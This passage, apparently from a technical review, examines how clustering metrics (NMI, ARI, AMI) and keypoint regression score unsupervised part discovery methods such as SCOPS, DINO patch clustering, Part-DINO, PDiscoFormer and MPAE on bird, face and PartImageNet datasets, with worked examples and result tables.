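It is 0 when groups and parts are unrelated. To bring it onto a scale from 0 to 1, Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, divide it by the mean of the two entropies:

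NMI = I(U,V) / ½(H(U) + H(V))

ARI is based on pairs of locations. Let P_U be the number of pairs that the grouping places together, P_V the number that lie in the same part, and S the number for which both are true. If someone shuffled the group labels at random, the expected value of S would be E = P_U P_V / (N(N − 1)/2). Then

ARI = (S − E) / (½(P_U + P_V) − E)

The score is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for random ones, and negative when the grouping agrees with the annotation less than chance would predict.

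Suppose a dataset has 12 locations, with four each on the head, the body and the tail. Grouping A keeps the head separate but merges the body with the tail. Grouping B splits each part in half, giving six groups of two locations.

The annotation has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.099. Grouping A has an entropy of 0.637, and since a location's part determines its group, the mutual information is also 0.637. The NMI is 0.637/0.868 = .73. Grouping B has an entropy of 1.792, and since a location's group determines its part, the mutual information is 1.099. The NMI is 1.099/1.445 = .76.

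Twelve locations form 66 pairs, of which 18 lie within a part. Grouping A places 34 pairs together, including all 18. Chance would give 9.27 within-part pairs, so ARI is (18 − 9.27)/(26 − 9.27) = .52. Grouping B places 6 pairs together, all within a part. Chance would give 1.64, so ARI is (6 − 1.64)/(12 − 1.64) = .42.

NMI thus ranks B above A, while ARI ranks A above B. Three more groupings of the same locations help to explain why.

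| Grouping | K | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: head; body with tail | 2 | .73 | .52 |
| Head; body; tail | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B: two halves of each part | 6 | .76 | .42 |
| Every location alone | 12 | .61 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying because putting every location in its own group reveals no structure, yet gives an NMI of .61.

### What K does to the scores

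Part of the reason is chance, because small groups easily turn out pure by accident. If we shuffle the labels of Grouping B at random, the average NMI is still .41, compared with .13 for Grouping A. Romano and colleagues call NMI unsuitable for comparing groupings because random groupings don't score a constant 0. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes NMI as favouring comparisons between groupings with more clusters, whatever else they share.

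The usual remedy is adjusted mutual information (AMI), which subtracts the average for shuffled labels from both the mutual information and its maximum. In the example, AMI is .69 for A and .59 for B, the same order as ARI. So the two scores gave different orders here mainly because only ARI was corrected for chance.

This correction matters much less on real datasets, which have far more than 12 locations. With 1,200 locations in the same proportions, NMI stays at .73 and .76, and shuffled labels score close to 0. ARI changes to .57 for both groupings. But NMI still penalizes fine groupings less than ARI does. If we split each part into four pure pieces, NMI falls only to .61, while ARI falls to .31.

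A corrected score can still mislead someone who tries many values of K and keeps the best. *FastAMI* (2023) notes that even AMI tends to favour groupings with more clusters when researchers compare several groupings with one fixed annotation. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) also object to the divisor that normalizes the score, because it depends on the output of the algorithm being tested. In their experiments on community detection in networks, the biases changed which algorithm looked best.

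Something similar seems to have happened with parts. *PDiscoNet* includes scores for an earlier method by Huang and Li on PartImageNet. As K rose from 8 to 25 to 50, NMI (times 100, as in all the study results below) rose from 5.9 to 7.6 to 10.2, while ARI fell from 1.5 to 1.3 to 1.1. The pictures do not suggest any improvement. With K = 8 the method covered the whole object with a single part, and with K = 25 it assigned no part to the object.

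A small K limits the scores in the opposite direction. CUB-200-2011 has 15 annotated bird parts, and several studies use K = 4. If all 15 parts were equally common, even merging them flawlessly into four groups would give an NMI of about 67 and an ARI of about 35. An ARI of 21 on birds is therefore better than it looks. Because this ceiling depends on K, scores for different K are hard to compare. On birds, the network trained in *PDiscoNet* improved from an NMI of 37.8 and an ARI of 15.3 with K = 4 to 56.9 and 38.1 with K = 16, but some of that gain was possible only because the ceiling rose.

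Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the annotated groups are large and similar in size, and AMI when some are small. By that rule, ARI would suit keypoints, where an eye counts as much as a belly, and AMI would suit pixel masks, where the torso may have a hundred times as many pixels as the eye. But studies of parts report NMI and ARI for both keypoints and masks. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) still uses these two scores, along with a keypoint error.

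### Leaving out the background

Background locations can dominate both scores if the table of counts includes them. Suppose 70 of 100 locations are sky and 10 each lie on a bird's head, body and tail. A method that finds the bird's outline but labels the whole bird as one part still gets an NMI of .79 and an ARI of .88.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore also computed both scores with the same formulas but counted only foreground locations, meaning those inside the annotated object. In the example, both scores drop to 0.

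On DeepFashion, ARI is much higher on whole images than on the foreground. Their method scored 90.6 on whole images and 46.6 on the foreground, while SCOPS, the method of Hung and colleagues, scored 81.4 and 27.6. The whole-image scores mostly reflect how well each method finds the person, so they make both methods look closer to solving the task than they are.

NMI and ARI don't require masks, because the counts can come from keypoints. This makes them usable on CUB-200-2011, but the scores then depend only on which group each keypoint falls in. A group's boundary can move anywhere between two keypoints without changing the result. The scores in *PDiscoNet* have the same limitation even on PartImageNet, because the study reduced each part mask to its central point before scoring.

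### Factorizing activations

Deep feature factorization, the method of Collins and colleagues, is an alternative to k-means. It builds on the fact that many convolutional networks replace negative responses with zero. One can stack the region features of all the images into a matrix A with one row per position and one column per filter, and no entry will be negative. The method then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product is close to A:

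minimize ‖A − HW‖², with H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each of the K rows of W is a factor, a pattern of filter responses much like a cluster centre. H has one row per position, which gives the amount of each factor there. Each column of H, laid out on the image grid, is a heat map of one factor. Because no entry of W or H is negative, factors add together without cancelling, which makes each one easier to interpret.

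K-means assigns each position to one group, but factorization can divide a position among several. Suppose the feature vector is (1, 0) on a bird's head, (0, 1) on its body and (0.5, 0.5) at the neck, where the receptive field covers part of both. Two factors describe all three vectors exactly, with the neck as half head and half body. K-means with K = 3 would give the neck its own group.

Collins and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, which is slightly deeper than VGG-16. On photographs of a gymnast, one factor covered most of her body. Using two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the balance beam. They interpret this as a hierarchy of clusters in the feature space. The method also worked on the Taj Mahal and the pyramids, which are not ImageNet classes.

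To score the factors, they turned the heat maps into masks and assigned a part to a factor if the mask covered more than half of the part's pixels. They then computed the IoU of the mask with all the assigned parts combined. This avoids pairing factors with parts one to one, but it favours coarse factors. On photographs of elephants, with K = 2, one factor had an IoU of .59 with the torso, back and head together. With K = 3, separate factors for the torso and the leg had only .25 and .21.

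When they instead matched each factor with its best part, the average IoU was highest with K between 3 and 5. They explain that larger values of K produced factors finer than the annotation, such as one for the ankle and one for the thigh. Low resolution also lowered the scores. One aeroplane factor consistently located the wheels, but its IoU was poor because the heat map was too coarse to outline them.

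### SCOPS

SCOPS trains a second network to divide the image, using the features of a frozen VGG-19 as a guide. Its main loss looks a lot like factorization:

L = Σ ‖V − Σₖ Rₖ wₖ‖²

The first sum runs over positions. V is the frozen feature at a position, wₖ is a learned feature vector for part k, and Rₖ is how strongly the new network assigns the position to that part. Rₖ corresponds to H and wₖ to W. Factorization must solve for H again for each collection of images, but the network can predict Rₖ for a single new photograph.

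Hung and colleagues added several constraints that encode what they expect of a part:

- The pixels of a part should lie close to its centre.
- When the image is rotated, shifted or rescaled, the parts should move with it.
- The vectors wₖ should be at right angles to one another, so that two parts don't share a pattern.
- Parts should lie on the object. To enforce this, the researchers multiplied the frozen features by a map from an unsupervised method that finds conspicuous regions.

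On CelebA faces with K = 8, the whole system had an error of 15.0, where lower is better. Without the loss on frozen features, the error rose to 28.5, which suggests that those features are important. With only that loss, the error was 23.5, so the constraints also contributed a good deal.

### Keypoint regression and the bird's throat

The errors in that experiment come from keypoint regression, the usual score before NMI and ARI. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Feature Alignment* (2020) describes it as the common procedure:

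1. Reduce each discovered part to a point, the average position of its pixels weighted by the strength of the response.
2. On training images with annotated keypoints, fit a linear function that predicts the keypoints from these K points.
3. Apply it to test images and measure the average distance between predicted and annotated keypoints.

To make images of different sizes comparable, researchers divide the distance by the size of the object. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment* (2024) uses the distance between the eyes for faces and the bounding box for birds.

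The idea is that consistent parts should predict other points on the object well. The linear function matches parts with keypoints, so no one has to do it by hand, but fitting it takes many labels. Hung and colleagues fitted theirs on 5,379 annotated faces and tested it on 283.

They acknowledged some of its weaknesses. SCOPS often assigns both wings of a bird to one part. This is reasonable, but when the wings are spread, the centre of that part lies on the body and helps little in finding either wing. The error also kept falling as K grew, from 25.5 with two parts to 15.0 with eight and 14.7 with ten, although the last two parts added matched no meaningful area of the face.

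Choudhury and colleagues found a more serious problem by testing predictors that contain almost no information about parts. The table gives their results for all species in CUB-200-2011, with K = 4 for the actual methods.

| What the prediction uses | Keypoint error | Foreground NMI | Foreground ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the image | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre of the annotated keypoints | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
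| Annotated throat alone | 12.1 | 11.6 | −16.2 |
| SCOPS | 12.6 | 39.1 | 17.9 |
| Method of Choudhury and colleagues | 9.2 | 46.0 | 21.0 |

Knowing only where the throat is gives a lower error than SCOPS does with four parts. The linear function can learn the average distance from the throat up to the crown and down to the tail, so it can estimate where those parts are from one exact point. A method could therefore find one good part, divide the rest of the bird at random, and still have a low error. This weakness is visible in the negative ARI, which means that the throat alone agrees with the annotated parts less than shuffled labels would.

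The baselines also cast doubt on older results. In 2019, Hung and colleagues compared SCOPS with a landmark method that they had re-implemented from earlier work. On the first three species of the dataset, the landmark method had errors of 28.2 to 30.1, while always guessing the midpoint of the image gives 26.7 to 27.3. Deep feature factorization had errors of 21.6 to 22.4, about the same as guessing the centre of the annotated keypoints (19.9 to 22.4). The 2019 comparison did not include these baselines, so readers could not tell that the landmark method did worse than a constant guess.

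CelebA provides a second example. In *PDiscoNet*, clusters of DINO features with K = 8 had a keypoint error of 10.7, close to the 9.8 of the study's own network, but their NMI was only 1.1, compared with 62.6 for the network. One cluster covered the whole face, and the others covered regions such as hair and clothing. That is enough to locate the face, and therefore roughly the eyes. But NMI is too harsh a measure here. All five annotated landmarks lie within the face, so separating hair, face and shirt perfectly does not raise the score.

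### How good is plain k-means?

On PASCAL-Part, Choudhury and colleagues compared their method with SCOPS, factorization and k-means, using K = 4 separately for each of ten kinds of object. K-means had a higher NMI and ARI than SCOPS and factorization for every kind. Averaged over the ten, NMI was 14.8 for factorization, 31.7 for SCOPS, 37.8 for k-means and 39.8 for their method. On cars and bicycles, k-means had the highest NMI of the four methods.

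The comparison favored K-means and Choudhury and colleagues' own method. K-means ran only on foreground pixels, and their method had annotated masks during training, while SCOPS and factorization had to find the object as well as divide it. The scores covered whole images, so mistakes about the background lowered the scores of SCOPS and factorization. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that learning both tasks at once may have harmed performance on both.

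Their results on birds show how much this could matter. On foreground scores, SCOPS had an NMI of 39.1, k-means 34.9 and factorization 32.4, so SCOPS did better than k-means, whereas k-means did better on PASCAL-Part. With the background included, factorization scored higher than SCOPS, at 25.9 to 24.4. The datasets differ in other ways, but it would be rash to conclude from PASCAL-Part that k-means divides objects better than SCOPS does.

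Choudhury and colleagues doubt that clustering frozen features is enough to find parts. They ran k-means with K = 4 on successive layers of VGG-19 and displayed the clusters. Some clusters followed edges and outlines instead of covering parts, which they attribute to receptive fields that straddle two or more parts. As with the neck in the factorization example, features wherever two regions meet are mixtures of both, and these mixtures can be more similar to one another than to either region.

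The evidence for this is a set of pictures, with no score for each layer, so we can't tell how often it happens. It clearly doesn't ruin the groups altogether, since k-means came within about two points of the full method on PASCAL-Part. The gap was wider on birds (34.9 against 46.0) and on clothing (30.3 against 44.8).

Some of that gap comes from a loss in their method that favours parts of nearly uniform colour and is computed directly from the pixels, not from the frozen features. Without it, foreground NMI fell from 46.0 to 38.5 on birds and from 44.8 to 31.3 on clothing. This makes sense because shirts and trousers are often a single colour, but it means a good score on DeepFashion is weak evidence that a network's features represent garments.

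### Replacing supervised features

NMI dropped when Choudhury and colleagues removed class labels from both of their networks. This drop may not mean that features need class labels to capture parts well, because the label-free frozen network was a VGG-16 trained with DeepCluster, an early self-supervised method.

The result was different when the researchers replaced the frozen VGG-16 with a DINO transformer. With a segmenter that still started from class-trained weights, the NMI was 43.9. With self-supervised starting weights and unsupervised masks as well, so that training used no labels, it was 42.7. That label-free score is 3.3 points below the fully supervised version and well above the 31.9 of the label-free version with DeepCluster.

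The absence of labels therefore can't account for most of the earlier drop. The DINO network differs from the VGG network in its architecture, its training method and the spacing of its features, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But two frozen networks trained without labels differed by about ten points, more than the 7.4 points lost by removing the labels from the VGG version, so "self-supervised" is too broad a category to compare with "supervised".

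### A frozen network or a trained segmenter?

K-means and factorization add very little to the network they are applied to. The groups depend on K, the mask, the choice of layer and which region features are similar, so their scores measure the features fairly directly.

A segmenter such as SCOPS learns from both the frozen features and its constraints, and it has millions of adjustable weights. If it finds heads, the frozen features may already have separated them, or the segmenter may have learned to separate them because heads are compact, uniformly coloured and in a predictable place. The ablations of Hung and Choudhury suggest that both happen.

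*PDiscoNet* trains the whole network, including the layers that produce the features, using species labels and losses that keep parts compact and distinct. On birds with K = 16, removing the loss that keeps parts distinct lowered NMI from 56.9 to 36.1, but species accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. So a network can classify birds almost as well when its parts agree far less with the annotation. The score of 56.9 came from training the network to find parts, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary classifier would form them on its own.

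The most informative way to judge a frozen network is to compare k-means on its features with k-means on something simpler, using the same masks and the same K. A trained segmenter can also help if researchers keep the segmenter fixed and swap the frozen network, as Choudhury and colleagues did. The differences between networks are then more informative than the scores themselves.

### Baselines a score should beat

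Low scores can still be better than chance, and some trivial methods can do quite well on NMI and ARI. Predicting a single point, such as the image midpoint, scores 0 on both, so that baseline is mostly a check on keypoint regression.

The simplest baseline is the mask itself, with the whole object as one part. Its ARI is 0 on the foreground but can be .88 on a whole image, as the sky example showed. Choudhury and colleagues' PASCAL-Part comparison leaves this baseline out, so we can't tell how much of k-means's average ARI of 66.6 comes from the mask.

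Position alone is a stronger baseline on the foreground. Suppose there are equal numbers of heads and tails, with 80 per cent of heads in the upper half of the crop and 80 per cent of tails in the lower half. Splitting every crop into these halves gives an NMI of .28 and an ARI of .36 without using any features. A fairer test on real data would run k-means on the coordinates of each location within the object's box. This could do very well on upright faces but should do worse on birds that face in all directions.

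Clustering regions by colour alone would show how far the "parts" are just patches of one colour. The ablation on DeepFashion suggests this baseline would do well on clothing, but it removed a colour loss from a larger system and didn't test colour alone.

The fourth comparison is with an untrained network of the same architecture. Random filters still preserve some information about colour and edges, and their receptive fields still blend neighbouring regions. If k-means scored 25 on the untrained network and 35 on the trained one, only the ten-point difference would be evidence of learning.

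Choudhury and colleagues report the image midpoint, the centre of the keypoints and the throat as baselines. Their k-means on VGG-19 features is also a good baseline for segmenters, but not for the features, because it uses them. The main results in Collins, Hung, Choudhury and *PDiscoNet* include no scores for position alone, colour alone or an untrained network. A foreground NMI of 34.9 for k-means on birds may therefore reflect a good deal of information about bird parts in the features, or mostly that heads tend to be near the top and differ in colour from bellies.

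## How the choice of image region changes the result

Clustering a frozen network's features with k-means requires choosing which pixels each feature represents. Vision transformers already compute a vector for each square patch, so patches are the obvious choice, but wings and beaks aren't square. On birds, replacing patches with regions that follow the image has raised NMI by 14 to 21 points, depending on the baseline, without changing the network. Choudhury and colleagues gained about 11 points by replacing one label-free network with another.

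### Clustering the patches of a frozen transformer

*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the patch-based method that later studies usually compare with their own. It uses DINO and needs no further training.

Even with the same network and layer, results can vary greatly depending on which vectors are used as features. A transformer layer computes several vectors for each patch, including a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value the layer mixes into the first. Amir and colleagues used the last layer's keys as region features. They tested the alternatives on the related task of finding the object common to a set of photographs. The keys reached an IoU of 79.5 out of 100, the queries 72.7, the layer's ordinary patch vectors 69.2 and the values 49.2.

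The method has five steps:

1. Cut each image into overlapping patches. Moving an 8-pixel patch by 4 pixels at a time instead of 8 turns the grid for a 224-pixel image from 28 by 28 into 55 by 55.
2. Run k-means on the keys from all the images together.
3. Decide which clusters belong to the object. The network also keeps one vector for the whole image, and the attention this vector pays to a patch indicates how conspicuous the patch is. A cluster counts as foreground if its patches attract enough attention in at least 75 per cent of the images.
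4. Run k-means again on the foreground keys alone, with K set to the desired number of parts.
5. Refine the outlines with a standard technique that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to share a label.

To see what the keys represent, Amir and colleagues projected the keys from 50 PASCAL-Part photographs of five animal species onto a plane. DINO's keys clustered by body part across species, while those of a transformer with the same architecture and training images, but trained on class labels, clustered by species.

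The projection suggests a sharp difference between the two networks, but flattening vectors with hundreds of entries can distort the distances between them. The keypoint errors on CelebA in the supplement to *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* are closer, at 11.4 for DINO and 12.8 for the class-trained transformer with K = 4. Both are much lower than the 21.8 for SCOPS. But a low keypoint error can come from finding the face without dividing it into parts, so these errors don't settle which network represents parts better.

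On birds with K = 4, Amir and colleagues reported an NMI of 38.9 and an ARI of 16.1. *PDiscoNet* lists 31.2 and 11.2 for the same method, dataset and K. A later method that scores a few points above the lower figures may not have improved on the original results.

### Patches that straddle a boundary

Rawlekar and colleagues suspected that the patch grid was limiting these methods. A patch on a bird's neck contains some of the head and body, but the network computes a single vector for both. DINO might still have learned to produce a clean feature for such a patch, so they checked 26,459 foreground patches from PartImageNet.

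For each patch, they measured the distance from its centre to the nearest annotated part boundary and its purity, the share of its foreground pixels that belong to its most common part. They averaged the features of nearly pure patches to get a reference vector for each part, then compared every patch with these vectors. Entropy describes how evenly a patch's similarity spreads over the parts, and the margin is the gap between its two highest similarities. A patch with a similarity of .90 to heads and .40 to bodies has a margin of .50, while a patch on the neck with similarities of .70 and .65 to those parts has a margin of .05.

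More than one part appeared in 21.9 per cent of the patches. Patches closer to a boundary had lower purity, higher entropy and smaller margins (rank correlations with distance of .71, −.38 and .36, respectively). Rawlekar and colleagues conclude that when a patch mixes pixels from different parts, its features are mixed too.

The effect is moderate. Mean purity was .952, which implies that even the mixed patches had about 78 per cent of their foreground pixels in one part. The correlations with entropy and margin also leave most of the variation unexplained. Distance from a boundary also isn't the same as mixed pixels. A patch entirely on the head may have an ambiguous feature because the plumage there resembles the body's, or because attention has brought in information from neighbouring patches. Comparing pure and mixed patches at the same distance would help separate these explanations.

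### Building regions from contrast

Rawlekar and colleagues' method, Part-DINO, takes its outlines from the image and uses DINO's features to decide which regions belong together:

1. Separate the object from the background with a mask from SAM 3.
2. Compute an edge map. At every pixel, measure how sharply the intensity changes in four directions.
3. Treat the edge map as a landscape in which strong edges are ridges. Place seeds in the valleys, at least 2 pixels apart, and flood the landscape from them. The floods meet along the ridges, and these lines become the outlines of the regions. This is the watershed transform.
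4. Merge any region smaller than 10 pixels into the neighbour with the most similar DINO feature.
5. Interpolate DINOv2's grid of features so that every pixel has a vector, scale each vector to length 1, and average the vectors inside each region.
6. Run k-means on the region features from a sample of images, and label each region of a new image by its most similar centre, as usual. The study calls the centres prototypes.

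If a dataset contains several kinds of object, the method computes a separate set of prototypes for each kind. It chooses which set to use for a new image by comparing the image's whole-image vector with the average for each kind. The sample images therefore have to be sorted by kind.

The regions mainly ensure that pixels on the same side of a visible edge get the same label. Step 5 doesn't undo the mixing, because interpolation gives each pixel a blend of nearby patch features, and a region beside the neck still draws on patches that straddle the neck. The averaging also usually combines only a few patches. With 500 regions on a bird that fills a third of a 448 by 448 picture, a region has about 134 pixels, fewer than the 196 in a single patch.

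### Patches against regions

To isolate the effect of the regions, Rawlekar and colleagues varied the unit used to compute the prototypes and the unit used to assign labels. The table shows the results on CUB-200-2011 with K = 4.

| Unit that receives a label | Unit behind the prototypes | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Patches | 32.8 | 14.0 |
| Patches | Regions | 39.3 | 16.1 |
| Regions | Patches | 42.8 | 18.1 |
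| Regions | Regions | 53.9 | 23.0 |

Using regions only for the prototypes adds 6.5 points of NMI, and using them only for the labels adds 10.0. Using them for both adds 21.1, more than the two separate gains combined. Rawlekar and colleagues explain that cleaner prototypes help less when the features compared with them are still mixed.

The patch baseline in the four-way experiment may exaggerate the gain from regions. It has an NMI of 32.8 for K = 4 and 49.0 for K = 16. In the paper's main comparison on birds, the method of Amir and colleagues with SAM 3 masks is also patch-based but reaches 39.8 and 56.9, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Against this stronger baseline, the gain from regions is still substantial, at 14.2 points for K = 4 and 8.5 for K = 16. However, only the four-way experiment changes one thing at a time.

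(Their tables include a keypoint error as well. They define it as the distance from the centre of each predicted part to the nearest keypoint, whereas older studies fit a regression, so their errors don't belong on the same scale as those in SCOPS.)

Blurred outlines don't fully explain such a gain, because scores on CUB-200-2011 depend only on the labels at keypoints. Regions may also help by changing how often k-means counts each part of the bird. Each region counts once, whatever its size, so an area divided into many small regions has more influence on the cluster centres.

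A one-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose the feature is 0 for a dark wing, 2 for a pale wing, 10 for the crown and 13 for the beak, and K = 3. Two of these values must share a group, and k-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance.

| | Dark wing | Pale wing | Crown | Beak | Cost of joining the wings | Cost of joining crown and beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
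| Number of patches | 50 | 50 | 30 | 4 | 100 | 32 |
| Number of regions | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 108 |

With patches, the best solution puts the crown and beak together and separates the two shades of wing. With regions, it joins the wings and gives the beak its own group, even though the features are the same in both rows. Rawlekar and colleagues didn't test whether this gain comes from how the regions are counted or from their outlines, but one could do so by weighting each region by its area in k-means. If the gain disappeared, it would have come from the counting.

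### Superpixels, region size and the network's own edges

Superpixels, small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, are a more familiar way to divide an image. The common algorithm SLIC clusters pixels by colour and position, with a penalty that keeps the groups compact. Rawlekar and colleagues compared SLIC with watershed regions on birds with K = 16, keeping the other steps the same. They also varied the spacing of the watershed seeds and tried edges computed from the similarity of DINO features.

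| Regions | Approximate number per image | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches | – | 49.0 | 22.5 |
| SLIC superpixels | 250 | 58.6 | 36.9 |
| SLIC superpixels | 500 | 60.8 | 38.6 |
| Watershed, seeds 15 pixels apart | 23 | 42.6 | 25.2 |
| Watershed, seeds 5 pixels apart | 150 | 62.0 | 43.1 |
| Watershed, seeds 2 pixels apart | 500 | 65.5 | 46.0 |
| Watershed on edges from DINO features | – | 56.4 | 39.0 |

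Regions shaped by the image content can give worse results than square patches if they are too large. With 23 regions, NMI was lower than with patches, because a single region could cover parts of both the head and the body. The scores levelled off at around 300 regions.

Without the watershed, SLIC with 500 superpixels achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement over these patches on both measures, although its compactness penalty makes some superpixels cut across parts. Switching to watershed regions added 4.7 points of NMI and 7.4 of ARI. Merging tiny regions by their DINO features had little effect. Without this step, NMI stayed at 65.0 and ARI fell from 45.8 to 43.9.

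The last row of the table is the most relevant to what the features contain, because its regions come only from the network's own features. These regions do worse than contrast-based regions for every K, which Rawlekar and colleagues see as evidence that DINO's features are better for grouping parts than for locating their boundaries. But for K = 4, regions from DINO's edges reached an NMI of 48.7, well above both patch baselines, so the features held more information about bird parts than the patch scores indicated. The evidence is weaker for K = 16, where the score of 56.4 is above one patch baseline and just below the other.

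In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) raise the concern that using image edges to explain an image classifier can introduce distinctions the classifier doesn't make. One of their photographs shows a person beside a car, and the classifier has no class for people. Edge-based superpixels isolated parts of the person, while five clusters of the classifier's own activations grouped the person with the wheels. With more clusters, the person got a separate segment, so the result also depends on the number of clusters.

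The objection has less force against Part-DINO, because its features still determine the grouping. If the network gives a person and a wheel the same feature, they end up in the same group even if the edge between them is sharp. But image edges can make a group's outline more accurate than the network alone could. A precise outline is therefore poor evidence about the features, and it is better to check whether beaks get a consistent label across many birds.

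### A near-zero score on faces

The change is most striking on CelebA. With K = 4, patch-based clustering had an NMI of 1.4 and an ARI of 0.01. Part-DINO reached 45.1 and 32.2, even though its features came from a frozen DINO network that had never been trained on facial landmarks.

Rawlekar and colleagues say the patch baseline collapses on this dataset but don't explain why, even in their appendix. A likely reason is that the baseline did not divide the face, which contains all five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth).

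The same problem affected MPAE, a trained method from *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*. Under one training setting, MPAE marked sunglasses and hands as parts instead of dividing the face. NMI fell from 59.6 to 25.5, and the paper attributes the size of the drop to the landmarks.

Some of the baseline scores are probably mislabelled. For K = 4 and K = 8, the CelebA scores that Rawlekar and colleagues label as a replication with SAM 3 masks are identical to those in *PDiscoNet*, which dates from 2023, before SAM 3 existed. The older scores also appear to come from the first version of DINO, whereas Part-DINO uses DINOv2. The comparison for K = 16 doesn't include the duplicated scores and shows much the same contrast, with an ARI of 0.03 for masked patches and 25.2 for regions.

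The score of zero therefore didn't show that the features lacked facial parts. The higher score also doesn't show that the network recognises eyes by their appearance. Amir and colleagues found that DINO's features encode a patch's position, strongly in early layers and less in later ones. On upright faces, position could be enough to separate eyes from mouths, so the 32.2 needs to be compared with a score from coordinates alone.

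An ARI of 32.2 is also closer to a perfect division than it looks. If the left and right eyes count as different parts, and so do the two corners of the mouth, a method that finds "eyes", "nose" and "mouth" in every image would have an ARI of only about 62.

### What a foreground mask changes

With SAM 3 masks, ARI on PartImageNet rose from 7.6 to 54.8 (K = 8), but the model also changed. According to the MPAE paper, the unmasked score came from a small transformer trained with the original DINO. The masked replication used the larger DINOv2.

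MPAE's results help to separate the effect of the mask from that of the network. MPAE learns to find the object without a supplied mask, and its developers trained it with both the original DINO and DINOv2. With K = 8, ARI was 63.7 with the original and 66.2 with DINOv2. The difference is only 2.5 points, so the mask probably accounts for most of the jump in ARI from 7.6. NMI depended more on the network. Switching to DINOv2 raised it from 26.9 to 32.9 with K = 8, and from 39.1 to 53.7 with K = 50.

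High scores on PartImageNet don't guarantee that a method divides objects into parts. Removing a loss that encourages each part to have a consistent meaning raised MPAE's NMI from 33.5 to 55.7 and its ARI from 65.1 to 76.5 on another split of the dataset, again with K = 8. But its developers report that the altered model sometimes just segmented the whole foreground. With K = 50, it found an average of 3.9 parts per image, compared with 9.3 for the original.

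One reason may be that PartImageNet mixes many kinds of object, each with its own part labels. Suppose there are ten kinds with four parts each, all equally common. A method that puts each kind in its own group, and so finds no parts, would get an NMI of .77 and an ARI of .38 even if only foreground locations are scored. Scoring each kind separately would remove the credit for distinguishing between kinds, such as snakes and cars.

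Part-DINO's results on this dataset are therefore hard to interpret. On the split with the jump from 7.6, regions gave higher ARI than masked patches for every K, but lower NMI. Rawlekar and colleagues call the loss slight and attribute it to NMI's bias toward many small, pure groups, but at K = 50 NMI fell from 40.4 to 30.1. On the other split, regions improved both scores for every K.

### What training adds

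Trained methods can learn where a part should end instead of taking its outline from edges. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) adapted *PDiscoNet*'s approach to DINOv2, using class labels such as bird species. The method learns a prototype for each part, assigns each patch to the nearest prototype, and averages the features assigned to each part. It then predicts the class from every part's average. During training, it randomly drops whole parts so that it can't rely on the bird's head alone.

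*PDiscoNet* had also penalised a part for spreading away from its centre, which suits compact shapes such as beaks better than long ones such as snakes. Aniraj and colleagues replaced this penalty with total variation, the sum of the changes in a part's map between neighbouring positions. For a part with sharp edges, this is roughly the length of its outline. Scattered specks therefore increase the penalty, but the distance between two wings does not affect it.

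Aniraj and colleagues also retrained *PDiscoNet* with DINOv2, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the new network from that of the new training method. On birds with K = 16, *PDiscoNet* had an NMI of 56.9 with its original convolutional network and 68.6 with DINOv2, and PDiscoFormer reached 73.4. About 70 per cent of the gain in NMI therefore came from the change of network. The corresponding ARI scores were 38.1, 43.4 and 55.8, so most of the gain in ARI came from the training method.

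How much each loss helps depends on the dataset. Removing the total variation loss lowered ARI from 59.3 to 25.4 on PartImageNet with K = 25, but only from 55.8 to 51.8 on birds. Removing the loss that makes parts move with the image when it is shifted or rotated had a larger effect on birds, lowering ARI to 30.6.

PDiscoFormer leaves most of DINOv2 frozen but adjusts a few inputs, such as the vectors that encode position. Freezing everything lowers NMI on birds with K = 16 from 73.4 to 69.5. Rawlekar and colleagues' table for birds lists only the frozen version, which makes Part-DINO look closer to the best PDiscoFormer results than it is.

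A network can predict the class correctly without finding sensible parts. With DINOv2 and K = 8, *PDiscoNet* classified 97.4 per cent of flower photographs correctly, but the IoU of its combined parts with the flower was 13.2 out of 100.

MPAE trains without class labels or masks. A small trainable transformer produces one vector for each part, and the method compares these vectors with features from a frozen DINOv2 to decide where each part lies. It then hides 90 per cent of the image patches, fills each gap with the vector of the part assigned there, and learns to restore the image. A hidden patch of wing is easier to restore if its assigned vector represents regions that look alike, so colour and texture influence which regions are grouped into a part.

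MPAE's developers list it as using no labels, which is true of its own training data but perhaps not of the networks it relies on. Its loss compares the original and restored images using a frozen VGG-19, which is ordinarily trained on ImageNet class labels. Removing this comparison lowered NMI on PartImageNet from 55.1 to 19.7 with K = 50.

The table compares the main methods on CUB-200-2011. The method in the first row builds on the original DINO, and the others build on DINOv2.

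| Method | Labels or masks used with DINO | NMI, K = 4 | ARI, K = 4 | NMI, K = 16 | ARI, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, Amir and colleagues | None | 31.2 | 11.2 | 50.6 | 26.1 |
| The same with masks | SAM 3 masks | 39.8 | 17.9 | 56.9 | 35.1 |
| Part-DINO | SAM 3 masks | 53.9 | 23.0 | 65.5 | 46.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | Species labels | 58.1 | 25.1 | 73.4 | 55.8 |
| MPAE | None directly; VGG-19 in the loss | 58.9 | 33.7 | 79.0 | 66.6 |

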